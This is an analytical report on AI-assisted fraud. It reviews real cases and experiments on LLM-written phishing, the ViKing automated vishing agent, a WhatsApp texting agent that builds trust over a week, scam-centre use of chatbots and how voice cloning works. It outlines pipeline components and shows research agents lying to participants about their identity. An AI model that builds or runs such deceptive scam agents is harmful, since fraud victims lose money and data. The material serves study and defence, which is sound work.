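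Reports differ on how much is still missing. Williams gives about €39.5 million, which is the decree's €95.18 million minus the returned and blocked sums. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports about €36 million, citing two unnamed sources, and il Giornale reports "at least" €36 million. The higher figure is easier to check because its parts add up. The lower one may reflect money that the bank recovered later.

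It is hard to say how much of this the clone accounts for. The pretext is old. Williams describes a US case in which a court sentenced a man in 2018 to 43 months in prison for his part in a ring that posed as executives and persuaded employees to wire money for "secret" takeovers. That ring took a little over $1 million, but il Giornale also recalls an earlier deception that took €18 million from the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont, so fraudsters could steal large sums without cloned voices. At Fideuram, forged documents and two sets of messages already supported the story before the "lawyer" called. Molesini might or might not have hesitated without that call.

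### How anyone knows that AI was used

The main evidence that the Fideuram fraud used a voice clone is that Molesini recognised the voice as that of Nastasi, a man he knew, who had no part in the affair. Il Giornale reports that it later emerged that the voice was AI-generated, but doesn't explain how. Reuters' sources also said that the fraudsters used AI. A gifted impressionist could still have produced the voice, though the gang would have needed to find one who could imitate this particular lawyer.

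The evidence is stronger for the Arup video call of 2024, which cost the firm about $25 million. An impressionist can't reproduce a colleague's face, let alone several at once, so the call is hard to explain without synthetic or altered video. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

The call to the mother in Martinez is weaker evidence of voice cloning, because she heard only a few sobbed sentences. Fraudsters staged fake kidnappings with a crying accomplice long before they could clone voices, and a frightened parent may mistake a stranger's crying for her child's. Her daughter was safe, which proves that the kidnapping was fake but not how the caller made the sound. The FBI's loss figure has the same weakness. It reports that victims "claimed" more than $5 million in losses to distress calls of this kind in 2025, but in most of these calls, presumably only the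 victim heard the voice.

In all three cases, the people impersonated (Nastasi, the Arup colleagues and the daughter) were real and could say afterwards that it wasn't them. "Daniel", the marine engineer, was invented, so no real person can deny writing his messages, and a victim will seldom discover whether a trafficked worker or a language model wrote them. Well-known AI frauds therefore tend to involve cloned voices and faces, while 71% of the losses that the FBI labels AI-related come from investment scams, where much of the AI-generated material may be text.

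Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. Molesini resigned on 12 March 2026, and the official statement cited personal reasons. The public learned of the €95 million only in late September, seven months after the transfers, when Corriere della Sera first reported it. A company that loses €500,000 is much more likely to stay out of the news, so the number of published cases is a poor guide to how often such frauds succeed.

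## Whether automated tailoring makes people respond

Researchers can isolate the effect of a better message by sending tailored and generic emails to similar people and counting the clicks, whereas loss figures also reflect everything else that changed between 2023 and 2025. In the largest such experiment, Czybik and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training.

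### How the Braunschweig experiment worked

The researchers started with only email addresses, which they collected from staff directories and departmental websites or guessed by combining common names. They searched Google for each address and kept the first five results. The searches found public information about 4,010 of the employees.

Small open-weight models handled the remaining steps. The three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 extracted information about the employee from each web page, and DeepSeek-R1 merged these notes into a profile. Phi-4 then chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders, such as a conference organiser or a training provider, and wrote an email in that sender's name. Most of the emails were invitations to conferences, seminars and collaborations. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. They could have used stronger models,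 since ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal trial.

For comparison, a senior researcher who specialises in phishing wrote tailored emails by hand to 100 people, chosen randomly from those with publicly available information. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Other employees received one of two generic emails. A person wrote the first, which told them to change their password for the university's file-sharing service. GPT-4o wrote the second, which invited them to a two-minute survey on internal communication.

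All the employees knew that phishing training was coming. A week before the first emails, the university sent them training materials and told them to delete anything suspicious. The phishing emails then arrived over two weeks from a server that the university had exempted from its spam filter. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the exercise.

Czybik and colleagues reported click rates of 10.0% for the automated tailored emails, 24.2% for the hand-written tailored ones, 4.1% for the generic password email and 3.7% for the generic survey. From this, they concluded that automated tailoring "almost triples" the click rate.

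### Comparing like with like

The 10.0% is slightly too low because it is clicks divided by emails sent, whereas the other three rates are based on emails delivered. Dividing by emails delivered gives 10.4%.

A bigger problem is that the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. The researchers could tailor emails only to people their search had found information about, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people it had found nothing about. Those people may use email differently, and some may no longer have worked there. About 17% of the emails to them failed to arrive, compared with 5% of the emails to people with public information. If those failures were due to dead accounts, some of the mailboxes that still accepted mail probably had nobody reading them.

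The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. The appendix gives these people's results, which allow a fairer comparison. The table pools the two generic emails and counts only delivered messages.

| Public information found | Clicks on automated tailored emails | Clicks on generic emails | Ratio of click rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
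| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| Everyone with a profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| Nothing found | None sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | |

Among people with public information, tailored emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. The generic emails got only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but "almost triples" overstates it.

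The paper's more exact ratio, 2.74, comes from counting the hand-written tailored emails together with the automated ones. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, gives the ratio as both "three times" and 2.4.

Even the 1.8 may not be due to tailoring alone. The tailored emails were mostly invitations, whereas the generic ones concerned a password and a survey. An academic might open a conference invitation with no personal details, but the researchers didn't send one. The comparison also depends on how effective the two generic emails were. Among people with public information, the tailored emails did 2.1 times as well as the password email but only 1.5 times as well as the survey. The password email closely resembled messages from earlier training, so staff had already practiced spotting such emails.

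BIFOLD expects higher click rates outside the experiment, because the models were weak and the employees had received training and a warning. That seems right, but the ratio of clicks on tailored emails to clicks on generic ones could rise or fall. Better models would presumably raise it. But if training mainly teaches people to recognise stock messages, untrained people would click on more generic emails, which would reduce the advantage of tailoring.

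The hand-written emails suggest that the software could be much better. They got 24 clicks from 99 deliveries, which is consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 34%, and the researcher who wrote them used the same kind of information as the models. Czybik and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but a strong model might well do better than an expert who had two minutes to write each email.

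### Why the longest profiles worked worst

In Braunschweig, people with long profiles clicked on tailored emails half as often as everyone else with a profile, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. This is surprising, because one would expect a fraudster who knows more about a target to write a more convincing email. People with long profiles don't seem to have been more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails exactly as often as people with short profiles did. But each group made only ten clicks, so this is weak evidence.

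Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the models used the profiles. A model given only a few facts put them straight into the email, but one given many paraphrased them and drifted towards vaguer topics, which made the email seem less personal. To test this, they compared the most frequent words in each profile with those in the resulting email. They found little or no overlap in 70% of the emails based on long profiles, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

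These differences look too small to explain why the click rate halved. The researchers also measured what share of a profile's words reappeared in the email, and the median was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the rest. This share would tend to fall with longer profiles anyway, because a short email can't repeat much of a long profile. The explanation may still be correct, but the measurements do little to support it.

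Another possibility is that people with a lot of public information, who are probably often established academics, have learned to ignore the many invitations they receive to dubious conferences. More facts also give a model more chances to make a mistake, such as mixing up two people with similar names, and the recipient is the person most likely to notice.

Whatever the reason, the result complicates the common advice to remove personal information from the web. On these figures, someone who cut a long profile to a short one would move into the group that clicked most. The deletion wouldn't necessarily make them more gullible, because people with short and long profiles may differ in many other ways. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that each additional public fact makes a person easier to deceive.

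### Details that fit and details that don't

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) examined more closely which details help. They recruited 180 working adults in the United States for an online survey and asked about their jobs and a coworker. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth the coworker's first name and a project the two shared.

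For each email, participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They said they would open the link for 31.9% of the emails at the lowest level, 36.4% and 36.3% at the middle two, and 43.0% at the highest, an increase of about a third from lowest to highest. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of intending to click (the number of people who would click divided by the number who wouldn't) rose by 28% with each level, which is a smaller change than 28% more people clicking.

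Most of the gain at the highest level came from emails in which a named person mentioned the participant's real coworker. Participants said they would open the link in 47% of these 300 emails. By subtraction, they said they would open it in only 12 of the other 58 emails at that level, or 21%, which is lower than when the model was given only the workplace. The model chose the senders, so other differences between the emails may be responsible. Still, mentioning a coworker doesn't seem to be enough on its own, and it may matter who does the mentioning.

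Participants also explained what made emails more or less convincing. Two thirds of their 329 comments about personal details were positive. The rest were negative, often about things the model had made up. One participant objected to an email about lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans", and another's employer had no events coordination team. The model made these mistakes even though participants had supplied the basic facts themselves. A fraudster's model that relies on web searches would probably make more of them.

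Some emails failed because the request should have come through another channel. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link. A company's website may list its staff and projects but is much less likely to mention that colleagues share documents through Teams.

More detail also made participants less likely to report the email when they didn't intend to click. They would report it in 37% of these responses at the lowest level of detail and 28% at the highest, while the share in which they would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. This matters to employers because one report can alert the security team to an attack on many employees.

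Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers are a poor guide to how often they would click in real life. They chose to open the link 37% of the time. Few people would do that with an email they knew to be fraudulent, so participants were presumably imagining how they would have reacted without knowing. The differences between the four levels are more useful, because the same people judged every level under the same conditions.

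### One email that suited everybody

In a trial by Heiding and colleagues, participants clicked on 54% of the fully automated emails, more than five times the rate in Braunschweig. The trial randomly divided 101 participants into four groups. The other three groups clicked on 12% of the control emails, 54% of those written by human experts and 56% of those that software wrote and people could correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the automated emails from profiles that GPT-4o had compiled.

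The models were much stronger than those Czybik and colleagues used, but recruitment probably explains a good part of the gap. Participants had answered flyers and messages on university mailing lists that offered a $5 gift card or donation, and they expected "targeted marketing emails" based on the details they had given. An email about their research interests was roughly what they had signed up for, whereas staff in Braunschweig had instructions to delete anything suspicious. Even the control email, adapted from ordinary spam, got three times the click rate of the generic emails in Braunschweig.

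The groups were also small, with 24 to 26 people each. Three people clicked in the control group, compared with 13 or 14 in each of the others. For the fully automated emails, this result is consistent with a true click rate of about 35% to 71%. The gap between the control email and the rest is too large to be due to chance. But the evidence that software performed "on par" with human experts is much weaker, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points.

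A formatting error makes that comparison even harder. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered the rest of the message, about 25 words, instead of just the phrase "list of available projects". Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Correctly formatted expert emails might therefore have done worse than the automated ones. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the mistake may have made the email seem more human or that the large link may have drawn attention, but they note that the difference may be due to chance.

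The trial shows that an attractive, plausible offer gets many more clicks than recycled spam, but it doesn't show that individual research adds anything to such an offer. The human experts wrote one email without researching anyone individually and sent it to the entire group. It offered places as research assistants to students "from diverse academic backgrounds", and it did as well as emails based on each recipient's own projects and interests.

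Recipients noticed the individual details. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, about 40% in the two AI groups cited personal relevance as a reason to trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The expert email worked because students and researchers at universities tend to want similar opportunities. Heiding and colleagues expect it would have failed with a more varied audience, where an expert would need to write many versions. If so, the benefit of automated tailoring is that software can find a suitable pretext for each of a thousand people who have little in common.

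The click rates might have been higher if all the participants had read their email. Only 60 of the 101 either claimed their reward within a week or clicked on a phishing link, and Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others may not have checked their inboxes. Dividing the clicks by 60 wouldn't correct for this, because the 60 automatically include everyone who clicked.

### Newer models and older recipients

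All three studies used models that are now long outdated, so it would help to know whether better models get more clicks. In an earlier trial, described in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's emails got click rates of 30–44%, while emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules got 69–79%. A year later, in the trial with 101 participants, software had caught up with the experts. But the experts' click rate had fallen to 54%, so the recipients or the emails must have differed, and better models can explain only part of the change.

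Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared AI-written phishing emails with those of its own experts since 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the AI emails' click rate was 31% lower than the experts' in 2023 and 24% higher by March 2025. If the experts' rate had stayed at 10%, for example, the AI rate would have risen from 6.9% to 12.4%. Hoxhunt has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, and some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than better models. Still, the trend agrees with the academic trials. If researchers repeated the Braunschweig experiment with the best models of late 2026, the automated emails could plausibly match the 24% that the hand-written ones achieved.

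Trials on students and university staff also reveal little about people over 60, who suffer a disproportionate share of AI-related losses. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on a link.

The volunteers received up to three emails each, 268 in total, so the click rate per email was only 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. These emails were not tailored to individuals either, but came from templates, one of which offered free coffee at a charity event. Heiding and Lermen had no control email and no younger group, so their trial can't show whether AI made the emails more effective or whether older people are easier to deceive. They point out that the volunteers may have been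 unusually cautious, because the volunteers knew the study was about email and received several messages within a few days.

### From a click to a loss

A click alone earns a fraudster nothing. If he sent 1,000 emails to people like the Braunschweig employees about whom public information was available, the click rates there suggest that tailoring would bring about 45 more clicks than sending untailored emails. At the 2.35% conversion rate that Heiding and colleagues borrowed from online marketing, those clicks would yield about one extra victim. Their low rate of 0.6% would yield one extra victim per 3,700 emails, and their high rate of 7.9% would yield between three and four per 1,000.

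The extra clicks may also be less likely than the others to lead to a password or a payment. Someone who opens a conference invitation expects to see a programme, and the fraudster still has to persuade them to hand something over. The workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues were especially wary of such requests. Of their 161 comments on what an email asked them to do, such as confirming a login or sending a document, 123 were negative. Tailoring could also make people more likely to comply with this second request, but a study that stops at the first click can't measure that effect.

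Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, tested phishing emails on about 9,000 university employees and recorded whether they opened an email, clicked the link and entered their login details. A stolen login is closer to a loss than a click is, although a thief still has to get money or data out of the account.

Many impersonators don't send links. The Fideuram fraud depended on replies to WhatsApp messages, and a romance-baiter needs weeks of replies. For these frauds, the nearest equivalent of a click rate would be the share of targets who answer the first message. Neither the Braunschweig experiment nor the two trials with volunteers measured that share.

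People who click may also avoid losing money because someone else intervenes. One of the 12 older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

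## Whether software can carry a scam conversation

Investment, romance and tech-support scams require conversation with the victim. Until recently, criminals had to pay or force a person to do the talking. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) reports that vishing (phishing by voice call) succeeds more often than phishing by email. But criminals can't expand it as easily, because every call takes up a person's time.

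Call-centre fraud still takes a lot of staff. Prokerala's *Bengal* (2026) describes a police raid that autumn on a fake call centre in Kolkata, whose workers allegedly posed as technical support for companies such as Amazon and Apple. Police arrested 24 people and found 53 desktop computers and written scripts. One group talked to the American victims while another handled the money.

Texting lets each worker deal with more people. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar. There he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even a 15-hour shift would leave an average of less than nine minutes per person.

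Much of a scam conversation follows a routine. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025), which describes a legitimate sales agent, points out that sales calls follow a predictable sequence of opening, customer objections, and attempt to close. This makes them easier for software to learn from examples. Scripted scam calls are probably easier to learn for the same reason.

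### How a voice agent holds a call

A voice agent repeats three steps. Speech-recognition software transcribes what the person says. A language model writes a reply based on the transcript and on instructions about whom to impersonate and what to obtain. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

Figueiredo and colleagues built such an agent, called ViKing, from commercial services and about 1,000 lines of their own code. Twilio placed the calls, Google's software transcribed them, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the replies and ElevenLabs supplied ready-made voices. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and has long been outdated.

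The person on the phone hears silence while each step runs. People in conversation usually answer within a fraction of a second, so a long gap sounds odd. To shorten the gap, ViKing sent each word to the synthesiser as soon as the model had produced it. The delay still averaged about two seconds, and it was longer in a quarter of the calls.

The agent also has to judge when the other person has finished speaking. Waiting longer adds to the silence, but waiting less means interrupting people who have only paused. ViKing often cut in while people were looking something up or spelling out a password. One participant suggested that it say "mhmm" while listening. Timing is much easier in text chat, where a reply that takes a few minutes looks normal.

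### The ViKing experiment

Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played a secretary at a fictitious company and could look up public and sensitive company information during calls. ViKing rang each person three times. In two of the calls it played a harmless caller, such as a courier who needed the company's address. In the other, it tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. Participants didn't know that the callers were software.

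The researchers gave four groups of 60 people increasingly strong warnings. They told the first group only to behave professionally. The second group learned that secretaries shouldn't give confidential information to unknown callers, and the third also got examples of such information. The fourth heard that criminals had already attacked the company by telephone.

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) disclosed the information. The share fell from 77% in the group without a warning to 33% in the group with the strongest warning. Readers can work out what people gave away by subtraction, using the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

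| Warning | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Username and password | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| General warning | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Examples of sensitive information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Company attacked before | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

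The share of participants who disclosed the chief executive's number halved once the instructions listed direct phone numbers as sensitive. Many of the earlier participants may not have known that the number was confidential, and a helpful secretary might well give it to a business partner. The 77% therefore partly reflects unclear rules. The bottom row is better evidence of deception, because 14 of the 40 people ViKing asked for a password or social security number gave it despite the strongest warning.

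Of the 116 people who didn't disclose anything useful, 61 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email to the company's general address, and ViKing then hung up. Moving the request to another person or channel stopped the attempt, whether or not they recognised the call as fake.

ViKing could improvise, though not always well. When one participant asked for the caller's full name and email address, it invented both. When another asked for the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call. It also sometimes read out an unfilled placeholder instead of the chief executive's name.

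After the calls, the researchers told participants that the callers were software, and 82% said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Since 124 people disclosed the information, at least 81 must have both disclosed it and reported recognising the AI early. Some may have overstated their alertness in hindsight, or recognised the software during one of the harmless calls. Still, an impersonator posing as a company may not need to pass for human, because companies use automated callers too, though one posing as the target's son does. Realism also seems to have helped somewhat, as participants who found the voice more realistic were more likely to have disclosed the information.

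The role-play makes the 52% a poor estimate of how real employees would behave. The participants were protecting a fictitious company's secrets, and the social security number wasn't their own. They were also paid to take calls, so they had little reason to be difficult. But they had all agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which may have made them suspicious.

The differences between the groups are more informative. Role-playing probably affected all four in similar ways, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. But the researchers recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Without human callers for comparison, the experiment also can't show whether ViKing was better or worse than a call-centre worker. It does show that tools from 2023 could hold a purposeful phone call, at an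 estimated cost of 50 cents to $1.16 per success.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) treats it as established that vishing can be automated, citing ViKing and a later system called ScamAgent, which remembers earlier parts of a conversation and breaks a malicious goal into smaller steps. Lacsina reports in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* that bots posing as victims have also kept real scammers busy for a total of 17 years over 2.5 million conversations, or about three and a half minutes per conversation. These bots have an easier job than ViKing, though, because a scammer wants to keep talking and the bot only has to persuade him that it might pay.

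### A week of texting

ViKing's attack calls lasted less than two minutes on average, whereas a romance-baiter has to keep someone interested for weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested a longer exchange by having volunteers text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other was the researchers' AI agent. The researchers told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online and didn't mention that one partner was software. The volunteers came mostly from a university community and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished.

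Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the relationship platonic. The agent played either a software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. It began with light topics such as food and hobbies. On the fourth day it pretended to have a fever to win sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the last day it asked the volunteer to download and review the app. The human partners recommended a puzzle app under a different pretext. Both apps were harmless.

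In a group of 22 volunteers, about ten (46%) complied with the AI's request and about four (18%) with the human's.

The volunteers also completed a survey about their trust in each partner, rating their agreement with statements such as "Talking to [Partner] helped me feel less lonely" on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged several such scales into an overall score, and the AI scored higher. If the volunteers had trusted both partners equally, a difference this large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its leads on reliability and on trust in online settings were weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

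The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both, which the paper doesn't report. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

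The requests also differed. People may find it harder to refuse a favour, such as reviewing an app that a friend has worked on, than a suggestion to try a puzzle. A fairer test would have randomly swapped the two apps and pretexts between the partners.

The human partners were amateurs with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would do better because they have months of practice and work under threat. But a real scammer may be handling 100 conversations at once. Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one praised it as "a very good listener". Its main advantage may have been that it was always available, which would be as useful to a criminal as greater skill.

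Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so volunteers had good reason to think that an app they recommended was safe. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would install an app for a stranger who texted them, let alone send that person money, though this doesn't explain why the AI did better. The daily minimum also required volunteers to keep replying when many real targets would have stopped.

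Some serious mistakes did not expose the agent. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. One volunteer asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, but believed it when it claimed to be typing between work projects. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner was software, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. However, guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers had probably noticed real differences and explained them away. A victim who became suspicious might notice them too, but would have no human partner for comparison.

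With 22 people, the trial can support the claim that a 2025 agent could keep up a friendly text relationship for a week and earn at least as much trust as briefly trained amateurs, but not the claim that software is two and a half times as persuasive as a scammer.

### What scam operations have automated

Gressel and colleagues' interviews suggest how much work such an agent could take over. Besides low-level workers, they interviewed 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists, and five victims. The paper's abstract states that 87% of "scam labor" consists of conversational tasks, but this figure comes from the one division they mapped. Dividing the work among teams does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described teams handing victims over to one another. These handovers would make it easier to replace one team with software, because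 victims already move between people without noticing.

Some operations had gone beyond translation and drafting by using bots to send greetings, with people taking over once a target replied. Gressel and colleagues consider full automation inevitable, although no insider reported it. The interviews support their account of why operations would automate better than their confidence that full automation will happen.

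The clearest case of a scam operation automating conversation is a network in Cambodia that OpenAI exposed in February 2026. The network advertised an escort service called "Klub Romantis" to Indonesian men on social media. The adverts led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There he received more automated messages, as well as messages from human operators using ChatGPT. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, using messages that ChatGPT had written or translated.

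The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI called the combination of manual prompting and a chatbot unusual. It thought the targeted adverts, not the AI-written text, were a key reason the network attracted victims.

In most of the other scams OpenAI has described, people ran the conversations. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated and generated short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. A year later, a network that posed as lawyers and offered to recover victims' losses still used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 used ChatGPT to make adverts recruiting "chatters", with promises of flights, meals and work permits. It would have had less need for them if software could do their work.

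Translation can greatly change a scam without replacing the worker. ABC News reports that criminals have built specialised software on models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and that this software lets workers chat in dozens of languages and lets their bosses monitor them. Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, targeted people including a pastry chef in Turkey and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan. His records list some 50,000 targets in one month, or about 1,700 a day, so most can have received little more than an opening message. He still had to chat with those who answered.

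Scam compounds also continue to recruit speakers of particular languages. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found job adverts linked to the industry that sought speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Such adverts would make little sense if translation software were good enough for every part of the job. The recruits may be wanted for phone calls, where a worker can't paste a message into ChatGPT before answering.

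The evidence for automated voice calls in real scams is thinner. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) describes an extortion campaign that compromised dozens of organisations in 2025, in which attackers rang employees and tricked them into granting access. It quotes the security firm Mandiant as saying that such interactive attacks have "a live person steering the conversation in real-time". *Νέα επικίνδυνη απάτη* (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026) reports that Greek police broke up a gang that had cloned the voices of victims' relatives, but a cloned voice doesn't show that software chose the words. The gang made more than €1 million, including money from its other frauds and thefts.

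Official statements often don't make this distinction. INTERPOL attributes a rise in African cybercrime losses, from $192 million to $484 million, mainly to "AI-facilitated scams", stolen login details and automated social engineering. These terms could cover anything from a translated text message to an agent that runs a whole conversation. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) reports that senior INTERPOL officials see AI making scam centres faster and more efficient, but giving a human worker a good translation tool would have the same effect.

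Investigators may also be missing the most automated operations. Gressel and colleagues found many of their interviewees through charities that help trafficking survivors, but a gang that had replaced its workers with software would have no survivors to interview. OpenAI can see only criminals' use of its own models, so it would miss an agent built on an open-weight model. Compounds are probably more visible to OpenAI than other gangs, because the insiders said their bosses had banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

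## How voices are cloned and whether listeners can tell

ViKing, the automated caller that Figueiredo and colleagues built, used ready-made voices. These are good enough for posing as a courier, but posing as the target's son requires a copy of the son's voice, which voice-cloning software can produce.

### From a recording to a new sentence

Most cloning software starts with an encoder, a neural network (a program that learns from examples) trained on recordings of many people. The encoder turns a recording of the target into a list of numbers that describes the voice. A decoder then combines these numbers with a written sentence and works out how the voice would say it, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. A vocoder turns the decoder's output into sound.

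A single number in the list seldom corresponds to a simple quality such as high pitch or hoarseness. The list is useful because two recordings of the same person usually produce similar lists, while recordings of different people don't. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared six speaker-recognition programs that describe each recording with 192 to 512 numbers.

Some decoders produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is over time. Others divide sound into short coded units and predict them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Both kinds have already learned from other speakers how people pronounce words and where they pause. They need the target's recording only for the sound of her voice, so a short one can be enough. But if she never laughs or cries in the recording, the software has to estimate how that would sound.

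Studies that tested clones on listeners are a better guide to how much audio cloning needs than news stories, which often say three seconds are enough. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) used two recordings per speaker with the commercial service ElevenLabs, and the clips in its experiments averaged about five seconds. Tang and Groh used another commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3, with one recording per clone. The recordings averaged 11.6 seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting.

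Other methods retrain the model on the target's voice, which takes far more audio. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, retrained an open-source model on at least an hour of clean speech from each of four newsreaders. A fraudster could rarely find that much for anyone who isn't a public figure. Listeners caught 63% of these clones, compared with 61% of the ones that Barrington and colleagues made from two recordings. A fraudster can evidently do without the extra audio, but the two studies used different software and listeners, so it may still help.

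A decoder can also start from another person's speech. The fraudster speaks, and the software keeps his words and timing but replaces his voice with the target's. If it can do this during a call, the fraudster can answer questions at once or sob at the right moment, without the two-second gaps that ViKing left before its replies. But a person then has to spend time on the call again, and he may have to imitate the target's turns of phrase. The listening tests below all used finished recordings, so they don't show how well live conversion works.

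### Whether a clone sounds like the person

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips always contained different words, and the researchers didn't mention that some of the voices were synthetic.

Tang and Groh ran a similar test with newer software, 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. The table gives the share of pairs that listeners judged to come from the same person. The numbers from Barrington and colleagues are for the median listener, and those from Tang and Groh are averages.

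| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

The newer clones seem less convincing, but Tang and Groh's listeners often failed to match even two real recordings of the same person. The earlier study used recordings that speakers made for the researchers, while Tang and Groh used clips from different interviews and podcasts. People sound different from one interview to the next because of the microphone, their mood or the person they are talking to.

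A fairer measure is therefore how far a clone raises the "same person" rate from the level for a stranger towards the level for the real speaker. The clones got 81% of the way in the 2024 study and 77% in the 2026 one. These results are much closer than the two studies' raw figures, and neither study found that clones match the real person perfectly.

Some of Tang and Groh's clones were much better than others. In 26% of the pairs, most listeners thought the clone was a different person, and in another 16% the vote was tied. Only about ten people judged each pair, so chance explains some of this variation. A fraudster can compare a clone with a video of the target and try again if it sounds wrong. The clones criminals use may therefore be better than the average clone in an experiment.

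These identity tests are closer to what happens in a family-emergency scam than tests of whether a voice is synthetic. The mother in Martinez had to decide whether the person sobbing was her daughter, and had little reason to wonder whether the voice was synthetic. Tang and Groh point out that a clone can be indistinguishable from a real recording and still not sound like its target. A clone with a slight metallic edge may still succeed if a mother recognises her daughter's voice and blames the phone line for the distortion.

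### Whether a clone sounds human

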